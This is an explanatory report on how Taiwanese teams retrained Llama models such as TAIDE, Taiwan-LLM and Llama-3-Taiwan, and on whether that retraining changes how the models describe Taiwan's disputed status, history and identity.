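# How Taiwanese fine-tuned Llama models answer questions about Taiwan's status, identity and history

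## Taiwan's disputed status and how a chat model is trained

Llama is a family of large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The American company Meta makes Llama and lets other developers download and change its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Since 2023, several teams in Taiwan have trained Llama further on text in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and released the results under names such as TAIDE and Llama-3-Taiwan. Part of their aim is political, because they want a chat model that describes Taiwan the way people there would, which is very different from how Beijing describes it.

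### Who governs Taiwan and who claims it

The Republic of China (ROC) has governed Taiwan since 1945, when it took over the island from Japan. Japan had ruled Taiwan as a colony since 1895, when the Qing empire ceded it after losing a war. The ROC, founded in 1912, was still based on the mainland in 1945. It then lost a civil war to the Communist Party, which founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) in 1949, and the ROC government retreated to Taiwan that year. According to *Taiwan* (2026), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, the ROC's elected leaders now govern 23.2 million people on the main island, Penghu, Kinmen, Matsu and some smaller islands. Voters first elected their president directly in 1996.

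The PRC has never governed Taiwan and bases its claim on succession. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025) that in 1949 a new government replaced an old one within the same country and so took over all its territory, including Taiwan. Resolution 2758 gave China's seat at the United Nations to the PRC in 1971, and the ministry holds that it also settled who represents Taiwan there. The ministry regards Taiwan's status itself as settled since 1945, when Japan lost the war. Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that the resolution does not state that Taiwan is part of China, that neither the ROC nor the PRC is subordinate to the other, and that the PRC has never ruled the island (Taipei Times, 2025).

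Beijing's argument is about who has title to Taiwan, while Taipei's is mostly about who actually governs it, so even a plain question like "Who governs Taiwan?" can work as a political test. Older history is also disputed. In a white paper of August 2022, carried in full on the Chinese Consulate General in Penang's *Development of China* pages, the PRC says Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times" and cites a gazetteer from the year 230. The Congressional Research Service starts its account with the Qing conquest of 1683.

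The ROC's constitution only partly contradicts Beijing's. Its amendments, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office as *Constitution of the Republic of China (Taiwan), Additional Articles*, open with their purpose, which is to meet the needs of the nation "prior to national unification". They give the people of the "free area" the right to elect the president and to approve any change of territory by referendum, and they allow a special law for dealings with the people of the "Chinese mainland area". The articles define neither area, but a footnote in a translation from Taiwan's Constitutional Court identifies the free area as Taiwan, Kinmen, Matsu and Penghu. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) explains that the special law also treats the mainland as ROC territory, defining it as whatever part of that territory the government in Taipei does not control. Ju-Chun Ko is a member of Taiwan's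 legislature who has built several tests of how chat models answer questions about Taiwan.

Under Taiwan's own law, the sentence "Taiwan is part of China" is ambiguous, because "China" can mean the ROC. Taiwan's government denies the unambiguous claim that Taiwan is part of the PRC. Politicians in Taiwan also disagree over what to call their state. Most of the public has a clearer view of its own identity. In a June 2023 survey cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan Explained*, nearly 63 percent called themselves exclusively Taiwanese, around 31 percent both Taiwanese and Chinese, and about 3 percent only Chinese.

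### Phrases that mark a side

Testers often check answers for set phrases. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) fails an answer outright if it contains any phrase on a short list that includes "inalienable part" of China, "One China principle", "province of China", "sacred territory" and "reunification of the motherland".

"Inalienable part of China" implies that Taiwan could not lawfully be or become anything else. "Sacred territory" comes from the PRC's 1982 constitution. "Province of China" implies that the government in Taipei is a local authority. A model could also learn that phrase from UN documents, which have used "Taiwan, Province of China", and Ko suspects that the international standard for country names has spread it further. The word "province" alone is weak evidence of PRC framing, because the ROC's Additional Articles also mention a Taiwan Provincial Government.

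Beijing's "one China principle" holds that there is one China, that Taiwan belongs to it, and that the PRC government is its only legal government. Under the separate American "one-China policy", Washington "acknowledges" Beijing's position, a word that some US officials interpret as stopping short of agreement. An answer that says the United States holds the one China principle is therefore factually wrong, regardless of its political slant.

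In English, Beijing usually says "reunification", which implies that the two sides were once united and then split, while the official English text of the Additional Articles uses "unification". Chinese uses 統一 for both, so a tester reading Chinese answers has to look for slant elsewhere.

The "1992 Consensus" is harder to sort, because people dispute both its meaning and its existence. In 1992 semi-official bodies from the two sides met in Hong Kong. Beijing says they reached a consensus that "embodies the one-China principle". In Xinhua's *Mainland urges Taiwan's DPP to abandon secessionist party platform, endorse 1992 Consensus* (2026), a PRC spokesperson was still asking Taiwan's governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects the consensus, to accept it on those terms. The Kuomintang (KMT), which brought the ROC government to Taiwan and is now the main opposition party, has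 traditionally read the consensus as one China with different interpretations, and takes the one China to be the ROC.

Su Chi, then the ROC's minister for mainland affairs, coined the term "1992 consensus" in April 2000, years after the meeting it refers to. In 2006, just after former president Lee Teng-hui called the consensus a fiction, Su told reporters that he had invented the term to ease a deadlock, according to the Taipei Times (2006). Taiwan's Presidential Office has published both views on its website. In one text it defends the consensus with newspaper headlines from November 1992, and in another it denies that the Hong Kong talks produced any agreement on "one China".

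The KMT's reading may also be shifting. FPRI's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026), from an American foreign policy institute, describes the party's chair, Cheng Li-wun, playing down the "respective interpretations" part of the formula when she met the PRC's leader, Xi Jinping. Focus Taiwan's *Returning to 'one China' status quo key to restarting talks* (2026) reported that in June she defined the status quo as both sides belonging to "one China". A model trained on older text will give the older KMT position, more because of the text's date than because of bias. The safest answer about the consensus says who holds which version. An answer that presents the consensus as an agreed fact favors one side, possibly without using any of the phrases on Ko's list.

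### Stance and framing

An answer's stance is the side it takes on a disputed statement. Its framing is the names, facts and assumptions it uses to present the matter, whether or not it takes a side. Here are three invented answers a chat model might give when asked what happened to Taiwan after the Second World War.

- In the PRC's terms: "Taiwan returned to the motherland in 1945. After its defeat in the civil war the Kuomintang clique retreated to the island, and the two sides have yet to be reunified."
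- In Taiwanese terms: "Japanese rule ended in 1945 and the Republic of China took over. Its government moved to Taipei in 1949. Taiwan later became a democracy and has elected its own president since 1996."
- With both claims attributed: "The Republic of China took Taiwan over from Japan in 1945 and moved its government there in 1949. The PRC says that Taiwan is part of its territory. The government in Taipei says that the PRC has never ruled the island and has no right to represent it."

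The dates in all three answers are correct, and none states outright whether Taiwan belongs to the PRC. The PRC version still leads a reader to believe that it does, by using the words "returned", "motherland" and "reunified". The Taiwanese version shapes the reader's view by leaving out the PRC entirely.

News articles show the same contrast. Xinhua's *Mainland says changes in Taiwan political landscape cannot derail China's reunification* (2026) attributes a spokesperson's remarks to her, then ends by stating in the agency's own voice that Taiwan being an inalienable part of China is a "fact". The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says Taiwan ‘reunification’ must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026) puts the disputed word in quotation marks and attributes it to Xi. A training corpus can include both kinds of article.

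An answer's stance and framing can also favor different sides. A model might deny that the PRC governs Taiwan and in the next sentence call Taiwan's government "the Taiwan authorities", Beijing's term for it. A yes-or-no test would record only the denial. Longer answers also show the framing, but a tester then has to judge it.

### How a developer trains a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each word that actually comes next. The model can pick up political leanings from this text even if nobody deliberately adds them. If most of the Chinese text about Taiwan comes from the mainland, the model becomes most likely to use mainland phrases when it writes about Taiwan in Chinese. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State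 Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found in six studies that government control of the media already affects models' output through the training data.

Continued pretraining repeats the procedure on new text. A Taiwanese team can use it to train a model on local newspapers, laws and encyclopaedia articles, few of which were in its original training text. The model the team starts from, here usually a Llama release, is called the base model. There is evidence that continued pretraining can change a model's political answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a dataset of state media, cites an experiment in which continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

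The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to converse. The developer collects prompts paired with example answers, called instruction data, and trains the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but on different text. Political content comes from whoever wrote the answers, which may be another chat model. If a team uses answers from a mainland Chinese model, its own model can pick up that model's phrases about Taiwan and its refusals to discuss the subject, as well as its polite tone.

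Preference training usually comes last. The developer trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The political influence comes from which answers are marked as better. If the judges consistently choose answers that attribute each side's claim to that side over answers written in Beijing's terms, the model becomes more likely to attribute the claims.

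Meta has not published Llama's training text, so outsiders cannot measure how much political content each training stage contains. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured it for OLMo 3, whose training data are open. They sampled English documents from each stage, excluding code and mathematics collections, and used two other language models to classify the sample as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

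| Training stage of OLMo 3 | Size of dataset | Documents with a left or right leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.05 TB | 6.0% | 1.8 |
| Further pretraining on filtered text | 180 GB | 4.9% | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 GB | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 810 MB | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Pretraining uses more than a thousand times as much text as supervised fine-tuning, and a larger share of it is political. The conversational stages use far less text, but it is more lopsided, and they come last. Counts alone don't show whether pretraining or the conversational stages have more influence on the model's answers.

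Ceron and colleagues also compared the opinions in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues and found a strong correlation (0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most of the models showed this correlation before any conversational training, and it persisted afterwards, which favours pretraining as the main source of the models' opinions. But a correlation over eight points is suggestive at best, and the issues were ones like migration and welfare, put as statements from European voting guides. The study also did not test retraining a model to change its view of a particular country, which is close to what the Taiwanese teams are attempting.

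### Two scripts

Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau write Chinese in Traditional characters, while mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia use Simplified ones. Software converts between the two character by character, so 台灣 (Taiwan) becomes 台湾, but the vocabulary and content stay the same. For example, the mainland word for software, 软件, becomes 軟件 in Traditional characters, although people in Taiwan use a different word, 軟體. A mainland sentence about the "reunification of the motherland" likewise still says the same thing after conversion.

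A training set in Traditional Chinese is therefore not necessarily Taiwanese. Script still gives a model a strong hint about where a sentence comes from. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found PRC-framing terms 3.7 times as often in Simplified text about Taiwan as in Traditional text. So a model may answer in more Taiwanese terms because the prompt is in Traditional characters, even without retraining.

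Taiwanese answers from a Taiwanese model therefore don't show that retraining produced them. The cleanest test would ask a base model and a retrained version of that exact model the same questions, in the same script and under the same settings. Any difference would then come from the retraining, so the test would measure how much a Taiwanese team's retraining changes Llama's answers about Taiwan. Testing versions saved after each stage would show which stage changed them.

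## The view that local fine-tuning gives Llama a Taiwanese outlook

The teams that built the Taiwanese models expect retraining to change how Llama describes Taiwan. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, the ministry that funds research, launched the best-known project, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), in April 2023. Yang reported in *NSTC releases new AI language model* that the Council wanted to tackle the "information bias" common in large international models and to take Taiwanese culture and values into account. According to *調查報告*, an investigation report by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, the Council argued in November 2024 that open foreign models often give answers that don't fit Taiwanese culture and values because they learn mostly from English and most of their Chinese text is in Simplified characters.

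Chang Chau-lyan heads Taiwan's National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), where TAIDE is trained. In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026), Chang says 90 percent of the Chinese text in mainstream models comes from China, and the article concludes that such a model "inevitably answers from a Chinese perspective" when asked about Taiwan. The article also credits TAIDE with accurate and complete answers about Taiwan within a year of its launch, but the magazine is a friendly source, since its own articles are in TAIDE's training data. In Taiwan FactCheck Center's *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要*, Tsai Tzong-han, who led the group that built the model, describes students who copy their homework from ChatGPT and fears that much local culture will disappear if everyone relies on one American product.

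In *TAIWAN-LLM*, Lin and Chen (2023) of National Taiwan University called their model "culturally aligned", meaning that it understands Taiwanese idioms, references and social norms. They never mention Taiwan's political status. The Council claims more, although it doesn't define the values it has in mind.

The reasoning behind both projects is that Llama learned mostly from English, so a few tens of billions of tokens of Taiwanese text (a token is a word or a piece of one) could make up a large part of its Chinese training data. That text uses Taiwanese names for things and treats Taiwanese institutions as given, and the model is trained on it last. The experiment with Chinese state media cited in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* supports this mechanism, although there it worked in Beijing's favour. Training on Taiwanese newspapers should be able to move a model in the opposite direction.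 How far it did so in these projects depends on what the teams put into their models.

### Taiwan-LLM

Lin and Chen started from Llama 2 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. For continued pretraining, they collected 20 million documents containing 35.1 billion tokens. Social media supplied 47 percent of the tokens, news 30 percent, reference material 16 percent and books 7 percent. They vetted whole websites rather than single documents, mainly to keep out spam and toxic content. The social media text is highly local because people in Taiwan wrote it, but it presumably includes the full range of opinions they post about Taiwan's status.

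The instruction data are much less Taiwanese. Lin and Chen took prompts from public collections, translated them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and had the same model write the answers. Fourteen public collections supply 97 percent of the 497,642 examples they list before user feedback, and a set of parallel Chinese and English news texts adds 13,104. Lin and Chen wrote only 947 conversations themselves, about one example in 525, to cover Taiwanese situations and idioms. If they treated all fourteen collections the same way, an American model wrote nearly every answer that Taiwan-LLM learned to imitate at this stage. Many of the prompts are general exercises in areas such as reasoning and coding, so probably few of them concerned Taiwan.

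In the last stage, users of the project's website rated the model's answers as good or bad. Lin and Chen gathered 20,000 pieces of feedback, kept the answers that users liked and trained the model to imitate them. This stage is supervised fine-tuning, because the training doesn't compare liked answers with disliked ones, although Lin and Chen describe their approach as including preference optimization. They left DPO for future work.

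All three stages train the model to maximise the average of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y when it follows text x. Only the text differs between stages. In the first, y is the next token of a Taiwanese document, in the second it is an example answer, and in the third it is an answer that a user liked. Any Taiwanese outlook the model has must come from imitating one of these kinds of text.

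Lin and Chen ran an experiment that helps to separate the effects of continued pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version without continued pretraining on the Taiwanese corpus and tested it on TTQA, a set of questions on common sense and Taiwanese culture. It got 56.3 percent right, compared with 70.9 percent for the full model and 59.2 percent for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The published percentages all fit a test of 103 questions, so the version without the corpus answered 15 fewer questions correctly than the full model and three fewer than Meta's. Fine-tuning on translated prompts and GPT answers apparently taught the model little or nothing about Taiwan. If local training changes a model's outlook as well as its knowledge, it most likely does so during continued pretraining.

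The feedback stage hardly changed scores on these tests. The smaller model's average over seven tests rose from 47.4 to 47.6 percent, and it answered one fewer TTQA question correctly. Adding more Traditional Chinese text didn't reliably raise scores either. When Lin and Chen added about 9 billion tokens from a general web crawl, the larger model's TTQA score rose to 77.7 percent, but its average over all seven tests fell from 54.0 to 46.1 percent.

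### TAIDE

The Council's project published its first model, TAIDE-LX-7B, on 15 April 2024. It also began with Llama 2, but the team enlarged the vocabulary first. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, and Llama 2's list has few Chinese characters, so many characters take several tokens each. TAIDE added 24,720 characters and words. The team took the characters from Ministry of Education reference works and found the words by analysing more than five million sentences from Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, news articles and the web. The main benefit is faster processing of Chinese. The new tokens may also help the builders' case a little, because Llama had not been trained on them before and learns their use from TAIDE's text.

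That text came to about 140 gigabytes, including 41.44 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and some English, mathematics and code. The Chinese part includes thirty years of reports from the Central News Agency, Taiwan's state news agency, as well as civil court rulings, laws, school curriculum guidelines and the legislature's official gazette. In *TAIDE*, an engineer's summary of the project, Li stresses that the team used only licensed data. The team negotiated for the data with government bodies and private publishers, according to TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*.

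The licensing probably has a political side effect, because a team that has to ask for permission ends up with a lot of text from agencies and established publishers, which mostly treats the ROC as the ordinary state that runs courts and schools. The legislature's gazette is more mixed, since legislators from rival parties disagree about what Taiwan is. Overall, though, a corpus of 41 billion tokens collected this way is unlikely to reflect Beijing's vocabulary.

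For supervised fine-tuning, the team trained some Llama 2 models to generate conversations, then used 128,000 of the resulting prompts and answers. These covered world knowledge, general knowledge, creative writing, translation, summarization, programming and "Taiwanese values". No other recipe here names values as a topic, so this is the most direct support for the Council's claim. It is hard to assess, because "Taiwanese values" could cover topics as different as free elections and recycling, and TAIDE gave no count or samples of the values conversations. It said only that it would publish the data later.

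TAIDE lists no preference training for the model. Its April 2024 slides included "Taiwan value alignment" in the plans for larger models, so the team evidently thought there was more to do.

Most of the fine-tuning was for office work. The five target tasks were translating from Chinese to English and from English to Chinese, summarizing, writing articles and writing letters. Chang told Taiwan Panorama that people mistake TAIDE for a Taiwanese replacement for ChatGPT, which "was never the idea". Describing Taiwan's status was a minor part of the model's purpose, though its training text may still affect how it describes Taiwan.

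Meta released Llama 3 on 19 April 2024, and the TAIDE team retrained it and ran basic tests within four days, which left little time to check how the model talked about politics. After the Council approved it, the team released the next version, Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1, on 29 April. The team could work this fast because the data were ready. TAIDE's model card, reproduced in *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*, lists the same 140 gigabytes of data and the same 128,000 conversations, which Llama 2 models had generated. It also lists 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and 2,336 hours of processor time, equal to about 24 chips running for four days.

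The card also suggests a system prompt (an instruction that a developer places before the conversation) describing the model as an AI assistant from Taiwan that is happy to help users from a Taiwanese person's standpoint. A prompt like that might make Meta's own Llama sound more Taiwanese too. A tester who uses it with TAIDE but not with Llama would wrongly attribute its effect to the training.

### Llama-3-Taiwan

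The largest of these models came from Project TAME (Taiwan Mixture of Experts), which National Taiwan University ran in 2024 with several companies and a hospital. The Taipei Times reported that the partners supplied nearly 500 billion tokens from their specialized fields and that training took 350,000 GPU hours, about 150 times what TAIDE needed for its Llama 3 model. Project leader Andrew Hsiao said TAME's two specialties were localization for Taiwan and uses in industry.

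Much of the data relates to industry. The model card, *Llama-3-Taiwan-70B*, lists general knowledge and material from law, manufacturing, medicine and electronics. Technical text, such as a manual for making circuit boards, teaches a model Taiwanese technical vocabulary but little about sovereignty. The team also thanks contributors for YouTube scripts, local media content and gaming content. The local media content is the part most likely to affect how the model describes Taiwan, but the team doesn't say how much of it there is.

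The team calls the whole process fine-tuning, but it almost certainly began with continued pretraining, since the team used so much text and the credits list a separate "pretraining data pipeline". The team then trained the model on instruction data, some of it synthetic, but doesn't name the model that generated the synthetic data.

Llama-3-Taiwan also comes in a version trained with DPO, which none of the other recipes used. The team doesn't describe the pairs of answers it used for this training, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them dealt with Taiwan's politics. DPO barely changed the team's published scores for both versions. On Taiwan Truthful QA, which the team describes as a test of localization, the 70-billion-weight model went from 80.95 to 81.75 percent and the 8-billion-weight model from 61.11 to 59.52 percent. The percentages fit a test of 126 questions, on which the larger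 model would have gained one correct answer and the smaller lost two. Both versions are public, so a researcher could ask each one political questions to see what the team's preference training changed.

Some developers skip continued pretraining. An individual developer made *llama 3.2 3b taiwan chat* by fine-tuning a small Llama model on 14,776 examples from TaiwanChat, a dataset published by Yen-Ting Lin of the Taiwan-LLM project. The developer started from Meta's Instruct release, so the model also reflects Meta's conversational training.

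| Model | Base model | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training by the local team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan-LLM (2023) | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 35.1 billion tokens, mostly social media and news | About 498,000 examples, mostly with GPT-3.5 answers, plus answers that users liked | None |
| Taiwan-LLM, experimental version | Llama 2, 13B | None | Same conversational data | None |
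| TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat (April 2024) | Llama 2, 7B | 41.44 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, plus English and code | 128,000 conversations from TAIDE's own Llama 2 models | None listed |
| Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1 (April 2024) | Llama 3, 8B | 43 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, plus English and code | 128,000 conversations, as above | None listed |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-70B-Instruct (2024) | Llama 3, 70B | Most of nearly 500 billion tokens, probably | Size not given, partly synthetic | None listed |
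| Llama-3-Taiwan-70B-Instruct-DPO (2024) | Llama 3, 70B | As above | As above | DPO on undescribed data |
| llama-3.2-3b-taiwan-chat | Llama 3.2, 3B Instruct | None mentioned | 14,776 examples from TaiwanChat | None mentioned |

Developers therefore usually did supervised fine-tuning without local preference training. All the main releases also had local continued pretraining, so findings about "fine-tuned" Taiwanese models usually reflect both stages together.

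### What the builders measured

The builders reported many test results, nearly all measuring language skill or knowledge. TAIDE wrote its own benchmark, taide-bench, with 500 questions on the five office tasks. TAIDE-LX-7B-Chat averaged 8.26 points and the Llama 3 version averaged 8.62, close to GPT-3.5's 8.68. The 7B version of Llama 2 averaged 4.42 and the 70B version 5.15.

Part of that gap may come from something more basic than writing skill, possibly that Llama 2 replied in English. Llama 2 scored 2.625 on writing articles at both 7B and 70B, though a model ten times the size should write better articles. TAIDE clearly made Llama more useful to an office worker in Taipei, but a model that writes fluent letters in Traditional Chinese can still call Taiwan a province of China.

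The Council drew a broader conclusion from the same five tasks. It told the Control Yuan that TAIDE 8B performed almost as well as Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B and far better than Llama 3 8B, and took this as evidence that TAIDE had an advantage in Taiwanese culture and usage. The tasks support the claim about usage, but they provide little evidence about culture and none about whether TAIDE would describe the events of 1945 differently from Llama.

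Project TAME relied on exams. The Taipei Times reported that its model outscored 89 percent of test takers on a past bar exam. The model also beat Claude Opus and GPT-4o, leading American models at the time, across 39 evaluations with nearly 3,000 questions. The bar exam is closer to the political question than letter writing is, because a candidate has to know the ROC's laws. But a mainland lawyer could learn those laws and pass without accepting that the ROC is a legitimate state.

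The team's table of scores shows more clearly that a model can know about Taiwan without having a Taiwanese outlook. *Llama-3-Taiwan-70B*, the model card for the DPO version, lists a score of 71.4 percent on Taiwan Truthful QA for Yi-34B-Chat, from the mainland company 01.AI, and 65.1 percent for Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct. On TMLU, a test of school and professional subjects in Taiwanese Mandarin, the best score in the table belongs to Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, from the mainland company Alibaba, just ahead of Llama-3-Taiwan. If these tests measured political framing, the scores would mean that the mainland models had a more Taiwanese outlook than Meta's. It is much more likely that the mainland models scored higher because they were trained on more Chinese text.

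TAIDE's results in that table are also less favorable than those it reported itself. Its Llama 3 model beat Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on Taiwan Truthful QA, 50.8 to 46.8 percent, a difference of five questions, but scored lower on TMLU, 47.3 to 55.8 percent. TAIDE started from the Llama 3 release that Meta had not yet trained for conversation, so each model's score reflects its own conversational training as well as any Taiwanese text.

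The best evidence for a Taiwanese outlook comes from a few sample answers. Lin and Chen asked ChatGPT and Taiwan-LLM where "NTU" is. ChatGPT gave the address of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and Taiwan-LLM described National Taiwan University in Taipei. When asked about "22K", ChatGPT suggested the purity of gold, while Taiwan-LLM explained that it refers to the low starting salary of Taiwanese graduates, about NT$22,000 a month. Neither question mentions Taiwan, but Taiwan-LLM answered as if the person asking lived there. A model that does this might well describe Taiwan's history from a Taiwanese user's position too.

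TAIDE published a sample with a similar assumption. The prompt asked its Llama 3 model for an essay about an old photograph, again without mentioning Taiwan. The model set the story in the Taiwanese countryside and dated the picture to the fifties of the Republic (民國50年代), or the 1960s. People in Taiwan commonly count years from the founding of the ROC in 1912, a system the PRC dropped in 1949. But the builders chose these samples, and they published no answers to the same prompts from Llama without the Taiwanese fine-tuning. None of the samples is about who governs Taiwan or who has a claim to it.

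Even less safety testing has been published. NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024) says the models can "prevent inappropriate responses" but reports no test of this. The team did remove text about gambling and pornography from the training data. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, TAIDE has published two test sets, taide-bench and a set of 140 items called TAIDE-14-tasks. Its model cards give results only for taide-bench, and none on political questions or safety. They also include a warning that no response represents TAIDE's stance, although the model is meant to carry Taiwanese values. Outsiders, not the developers, put statements about cross-strait politics to TAIDE and Llama-3-Taiwan.

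### From Llama to Gemma

TAIDE has since moved away from Llama. Its last Llama-based release, on 11 February 2025, used Llama 3.1 and could handle texts of up to 131,000 tokens, up from 8,000. By then the project was struggling to keep up with Meta. PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times* quotes Yao Chin-min, the computing centre's deputy head, as saying that Taiwan could not follow every Llama update. The Control Yuan found that TAIDE had six full-time engineers in its first phase and two in its second.

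On 22 August 2025, TAIDE released a model based on Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion weights. An updated version, released on 13 February 2026, added mid-training, an extra round of training on selected high-quality text (in this case Taiwanese) before the model learns to converse. TAIDE says this stage improved the model's grasp of Taiwan's culture, geography, history and social nuances, and reduced "translationese", Chinese that reads like a translation. TAIDE's timeline doesn't give the amount of text, but the Taiwanese blogger iamhlb (2026), in *當 Fable 一夜被關掉*, puts the total for continued pretraining and mid-training at 22 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, about half of what the Llama 3 version used.

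Results from the Llama versions may therefore not hold for the TAIDE model that people download today. The switch also offers a way to test the builders' view. iamhlb argues that Taiwan should keep its own data and evaluations and stay able to replace the base model when a better one appears. Replacing it would preserve the political framing only if the Taiwanese outlook comes from the local data. If it does, answers from the Llama and Gemma versions of TAIDE should describe Taiwan in much the same terms, even though Meta and Google trained the base models on different text. Both versions are public, so the comparison would be easy to run, but the team also changed its own training between the two, which could affect the answers.

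## The view that the base model's pretraining decides

The Control Yuan consulted experts on 15 and 16 April 2024, just as TAIDE was publishing its first model, and heard doubts about retraining foreign models. Hou Yi-hsiu, then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy Foundation, compared it to teaching a foreign student, who keeps a foreign accent no matter how much training they get. Lee Yuh-jye of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, said that Chinese makes up about 2 percent of the text OpenAI and Meta train on, and that Taiwan accounts for about 1 percent of that Chinese text, so it was no surprise that their models sounded like China. The Taipei Times reported that Lee had given a similar explanation in 2023 for an Academia Sinica chatbot whose answers described it as Chinese.

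In September 2026, digital minister Lin Yi-jing made the broader claim that a model usually has the views and ideology of the country that trained it, as 邱 reported in *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系*. Lin added that a model answering in Traditional Chinese may still apply another country's political narrative or legal system.

The case for this view starts with how little text local teams add. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and Taiwan-LLM added 35.1 billion tokens of local text, about 1.8 percent as much. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and TAIDE's version added 43 billion, about 0.3 percent as much. The instruction data are smaller still and can cover only a few of the ways a user might bring up Taiwan. In all other cases the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining. A fine-tuned Llama might therefore answer correctly when asked whether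 Taiwan is part of the PRC, but still write an essay about 1945 in the base model's terms.

### How much Chinese text Llama had

Most of the figures quoted for this argument are estimates, because developers rarely publish the share of each language in their training data. In December 2024 the Science Council told the Control Yuan that Simplified Chinese made up no more than 2 percent of OpenAI's data and Traditional Chinese less than 0.1 percent. OpenAI hasn't published the shares for ChatGPT. *All Languages Matter* (2023), a study of model safety in ten languages, gives 0.10 percent for all Chinese text in the training data of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The Council presumably assumes that OpenAI has added a lot of Chinese since then.

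Meta did publish a language breakdown of the training data for Llama 2, the base model of Taiwan-LLM and the first TAIDE. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 89.70 percent of the data was English and 0.13 percent Chinese. Meta's software could not identify the language of another 8.38 percent, part of which was program code. *MEXA* (2024), a study of how English-centred models handle other languages, makes clear that the Chinese figure covers both traditional and simplified characters. Lee's 2 percent is therefore too high for Llama 2 by a factor of about fifteen.

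Taiwanese text was even scarcer in Llama 2 than Lee thought, but such a small amount of Chinese is easy to outweigh. Meta seems to have counted documents rather than tokens, but if Chinese also made up 0.13 percent of the tokens, Llama 2 trained on about 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese. This estimate is rough, partly because some Chinese may be in the unidentified part of the data. Lin and Chen then added roughly thirteen times as much text from Taiwan, so by the end of continued pretraining, most of the Chinese text the model had trained on was Taiwanese. The "foreign accent" argument is weak for such a model, at least when it writes in Chinese.

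This view may be stronger for Llama 3. Meta hasn't said how much Chinese is in Llama 3's training data, but about 8 percent of the data is multilingual, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), which tests what models know about nine countries. Chinese isn't among the eight languages that Meta optimized the model for. In FineWeb-2, a large open collection of web text in languages other than English, 12.66 percent of the documents are in Mandarin, according to *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model. If Chinese had the same share of Llama 3's multilingual text, it would come to roughly 150 billion tokens, three and a half times what TAIDE added, and Taiwanese text would still be a minority of the model's Chinese. Project TAME's nearly 500 billion tokens would exceed the original Chinese even on this guess, although much of that text came from industry.

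### Collecting Taiwanese text

The Control Yuan blamed the government for much of the shortage. TAIDE had obtained only 58 public-sector datasets, mostly by asking one agency at a time, and 13 of them came from official periodicals. Only two of the 58, a Ministry of Finance glossary and a list of tourist attractions in Tainan, were available in full on the government's open-data platform. The platform has more than 50,000 datasets, but most are statistics and lists, which are little use for teaching a model to write. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had offered TAIDE about 1,692 datasets in 2023. TAIDE used none of them, and the ministry didn't know that.

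Copying official websites was no easier. Of the 186 that the ministry checked, only four had waived copyright completely. The state-run Central News Agency asked TAIDE for a fee, while ETtoday, a private news site, offered its articles for free. These findings are better evidence of how badly the government organized its data than of how much text TAIDE had, since the team still collected more than 40 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese.

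The government launched a shared collection, the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, on 24 December 2025. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online!* put it at 600 million tokens, with more than 200 agencies taking part. The Taipei Times reported 1.1 billion tokens by late January, and iamhlb reported 1.46 billion by July. SETN's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容* put it at over 2 billion shortly before the ministry began asking private owners for text in September. By 4 December 2026 it held 6.5 billion, according to yam News' *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026).

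More than half of the present total, about 3.5 billion tokens, comes from the Ministry of Environment and consists of material such as research on water quality and climate. It will teach a model Taiwanese terms and place names, but probably very little of it concerns Taiwan's history or status. The Ministry of Culture's contribution, which includes literary yearbooks and works on history, is more relevant.

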